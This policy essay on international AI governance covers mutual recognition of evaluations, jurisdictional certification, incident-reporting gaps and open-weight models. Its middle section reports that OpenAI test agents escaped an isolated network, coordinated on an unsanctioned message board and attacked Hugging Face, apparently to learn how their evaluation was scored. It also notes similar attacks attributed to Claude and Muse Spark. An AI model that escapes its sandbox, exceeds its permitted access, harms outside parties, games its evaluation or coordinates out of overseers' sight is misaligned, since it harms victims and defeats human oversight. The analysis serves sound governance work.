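Suppose a European rule requires developers to train a safeguard into their models. Using the safeguard worldwide would cost one developer €5 million in lost business outside Europe, while training and maintaining a second model would cost €50 million. The developer will sell the safer model everywhere. A rule requiring labels doesn't create the same incentive, because the developer can switch them off outside Europe at almost no cost.

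A company can also keep a model out of the EU market. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, did not allow companies based in the EU to use the versions that could interpret images. The Commission cannot take a model off the market if its developer never sells it, though it still has some influence over a developer that earns money in Europe from other products.

### One test for several countries

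Mutual recognition means that one authority accepts another's test or certificate instead of repeating the work. OECD members have done this for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory in one member country tests a pesticide by the agreed methods, the other members must accept the data, but each still decides whether to allow the pesticide. This arrangement would also suit AI, since countries can share a measurement and still set different limits.

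Recognising a certificate goes further, because the importing country also accepts a foreign certifier's judgement. Article 39 of the AI Act permits this for high-risk systems if the certifier's country has an agreement with the EU. The article does not cover evaluations of general-purpose models.

If ten countries each test the same twelve new models a year, they run 120 evaluations, whereas full mutual recognition would require only twelve. But repeated tests catch mistakes. If one evaluation misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time, two independent evaluations both miss it 4% of the time, and three all miss it 0.8% of the time. Having two institutes evaluate each model would take only 24 evaluations. The improvement would be smaller in practice because institutes use similar methods and would miss some of the same problems, but a second evaluation is probably worthwhile for the most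 serious dangers.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, combined recognition with trade in a scheme called jurisdictional certification. It has four steps:

1. A new International AI Organization sets minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
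3. The organization checks the country's rules and supervision, and certifies the country if they are adequate.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export AI chips to them.

The organization could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with outsiders would then lose its certificate, so the scheme would partly enforce itself.

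Similar arrangements exist in aviation and the shrimp trade. A UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines. After an audit found serious weaknesses in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Since 1989, American law has restricted shrimp imports from countries that the United States has not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998, the World Trade Organization faulted the way the United States applied this law, but in 2001 it accepted a more flexible approach. A ban on uncertified AI products would therefore have some chance of surviving a legal challenge if the countries imposing it negotiated fairly and accepted different rules that worked equally well.

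Whether a country joins depends on its customers. Let P be its profit from selling AI products abroad, s the share of that profit earned in certified countries, and c the net cost of meeting the standards. Joining pays if

sP > c

If P is 10 and c is 2, certified countries must account for more than a fifth of the profit. A club of small countries would attract few others, but one that included the EU or the United States could grow quickly, because each new member raises s for everyone still outside.

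The scheme has weaknesses. A customs officer cannot tell whether engineers designed a car with an uncertified model, so officials would have to trust the records importers were required to keep. Few countries could do without American AI, and auditors would know this when they assessed the United States. The scheme also leaves out military AI.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face break-in, and when

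OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a network meant to be isolated from the internet. In late May, a team at the company first noticed that models were getting out of the network. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report, summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

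The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to a timeline by Fortune (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had not known its agents were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but it could not name the attacker. OpenAI admitted its role five days later (both dates are from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

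It is less clear what the American government knew. On 23 July the FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had reported the matter. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to a Bloomberg report cited by KQED.

OpenAI then invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at its offices and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, whereas Hugging Face thought they wanted the answers. The investigators wrote that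 OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the report. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings of May and June.

METR has since called for deeper independent investigations. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Aviation again offers a precedent. The country where an airliner crashes leads the inquiry, and the countries where it was designed and registered may send representatives. No comparable rule gives a victim's country a place in an AI inquiry.

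Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, Gao reports. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it requested information later that month. Stanciuc reports that a decision on formal investigations could be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-in might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers dispute this.

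In the United States, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states seeking answers. Alabama issued a subpoena. California opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

No public account describes an international body taking part in the response. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance had met in Geneva two days before the attack began, but it has no power to investigate. In the same month, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, but that organisation had barely been set up.

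### The missing links

| From | To | What could have passed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing staff | A regulator | The escapes noticed in May and June | No clear duty to report them |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | A warning during the attack | OpenAI did not know of it |
| OpenAI | California | An incident report | The law arguably did not apply |
| OpenAI | The EU's AI Office | An incident report | The duty may not cover an unreleased model |
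| California | The Commission | The number of similar incidents | Each asked OpenAI separately |
| Investigators | Other developers | Lessons about isolating models | No public body had the job of issuing a warning |

The earliest of the missing reports would have been the most valuable. If the law had required OpenAI to report the alert of 27 June, California's 15-day deadline would have made the report due on 12 July, the day before the attack ended. A 72-hour deadline, like the one in New York's new law, would have made it due on 30 June, nine days before the attack began. Even then, an official would have needed enough knowledge and authority to have the test stopped.

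It is unclear whether California's narrow definition of an incident covered the break-in. KQED concludes that the law excludes safety evaluations like this one. Arnold and Llerena are less certain, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking ability. They think it would be harder to show that the break-in revealed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law also requires. A company should not have to settle such questions before it sends a report, because officials need the report to answer them. Arnold and Llerena recommend that companies report unexpected dangerous abilities and safety failures before harm occurs.

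The AI Act's gap for unreleased models mattered too, because OpenAI said that an internal research model did most of the work. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this gap a structural loophole. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The Commission may have a stronger case over Sol's role if OpenAI was already selling the model in Europe.

The threshold for a "serious incident" is also vague. OpenAI filed at least one report that the Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

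Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California eventually relied on general law, suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. In the same month, the Commission was still asking OpenAI how many incidents there had been, and there is no public sign that California had shared its figure.

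California's lawsuit seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. More importantly, the suit demands changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of related profits. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge and that it has been open about its own problems (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

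OpenAI's reply is also an argument for better warnings. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organisations during tests, and Huxiu lists a similar case involving Meta's Muse Spark. If one developer had promptly told the others how its isolation had failed, they could have checked their own.

### What 24 countries have in place

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) suggests that these gaps are common. It uses public information available by 31 August to grade 24 countries on 22 indicators across six dimensions: institutions, technical safety, verification, emergency response, accountability and international coordination. The two highest grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

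| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Recognising foreign certificates and enforcing rules across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Notifying other countries and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
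| Governing data, supply chains and open models | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |

Governments are thus much better at writing standards and attending meetings than at sharing bad news. About a quarter of the 24 countries is only six. The survey of middle powers found the same weakness using another method, which makes the result more credible, although both studies relied mainly on published documents.

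The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual Chinese conference. Two of the assessment's three leaders work at Chinese institutions. The third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also chairs the EU's scientific panel on AI, according to Uuk. The writing group came from Chinese universities and institutes and the conference, and the contributors included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. China's government was among those assessed. The same programme's 2025 report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argued for a system centred on the UN. This background is a good reason to treat the choice of indicators with some care, though it doesn't show that the grades are wrong.

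The report warns against using its results as a ranking or applying them to other countries. Only three of the 24 countries belong to the lower income groups, and France, Germany and Italy share much of their law through the EU. The assessment excludes military AI and would miss secret arrangements between governments. It also mainly measures whether an arrangement exists. California had a reporting law in July 2026, but it arguably did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

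The report recommends common fields for incident reports, named contacts in each country, deadlines for replies and joint exercises. It cites a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026 that tested how countries would share information in a health emergency. A similar exercise for AI would be a cheap way to find gaps, such as EU regulators not knowing whom to contact in California's government.

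### Several duties for one event

More reporting rules could create the opposite problem. If a company's model contributed to a death, the company might have to meet separate deadlines under the EU's Code, California's law and, from January 2027, New York's. If the same event involved a data breach, European privacy law could add a 72-hour deadline. The company can work to the shortest deadline, but its engineers may spend the first three days filling in forms instead of containing the damage.

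Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report after the emergency. A shared form would also help, because a company could write one account and send it to every authority. Each authority could still ask additional questions.

Conflicting duties are harder to fix. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chat records it would normally have deleted, but European privacy law limits how long companies may keep personal data. A Chinese developer could face a similar conflict if the AI Office demanded documents, because Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without approval. A common form cannot resolve these conflicts, so the governments would have to agree on exceptions.

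Authorities can also duplicate each other's work and still leave a gap. After the break-in, 15 states, California and the Commission all questioned OpenAI, but none had a clear right to hear about the warnings in May.

### Open-weight models across borders

Most of these links depend on a company keeping control of its model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people in many countries have downloaded it.

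American companies large and small are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to a report published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, November 2026). The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

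A ban on certain uses is practical because the government can inspect its own contractors, but it gives much less protection against criminals, who can download the same weights and will not declare them. The proposal also sorts models by nationality, although a poorly guarded American open model could help someone make a biological weapon just as well as a Chinese one. Replacing Chinese models with American ones would therefore reduce dependence on China but not necessarily that danger.

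Other links between countries are also weak when developers publish model weights. China's pre-launch checks cover services offered to the public in China, and a developer in Hangzhou can publish weights for the rest of the world without offering such a service. Jurisdictional certification relies on import bans, but a free download doesn't go through customs. Compute thresholds may also miss these models. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the parameters used and the training tokens (the 6ND formula) gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, although V3 was among the strongest open-weight models of its day.

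Platforms that host weights are one of the few places left to intervene. If Hugging Face removed a dangerous model, most casual users would not look further, but determined attackers would search elsewhere. In 2023, they could find Meta's first Llama model on file-sharing networks after it leaked. The World Internet Conference report recommends releasing models in phases according to their abilities and potential for misuse. A developer could first offer a model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and switch the model off, and publish the weights only if it found nothing alarming.

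Countries that cannot recall a model can still prepare for it, because open-weight models tend to gain abilities after the leading closed ones. If a closed model shows a dangerous skill in January and open-weight models usually follow nine months later, governments have until October to strengthen defences such as screening DNA orders. They can use those months only if they receive the January test results.
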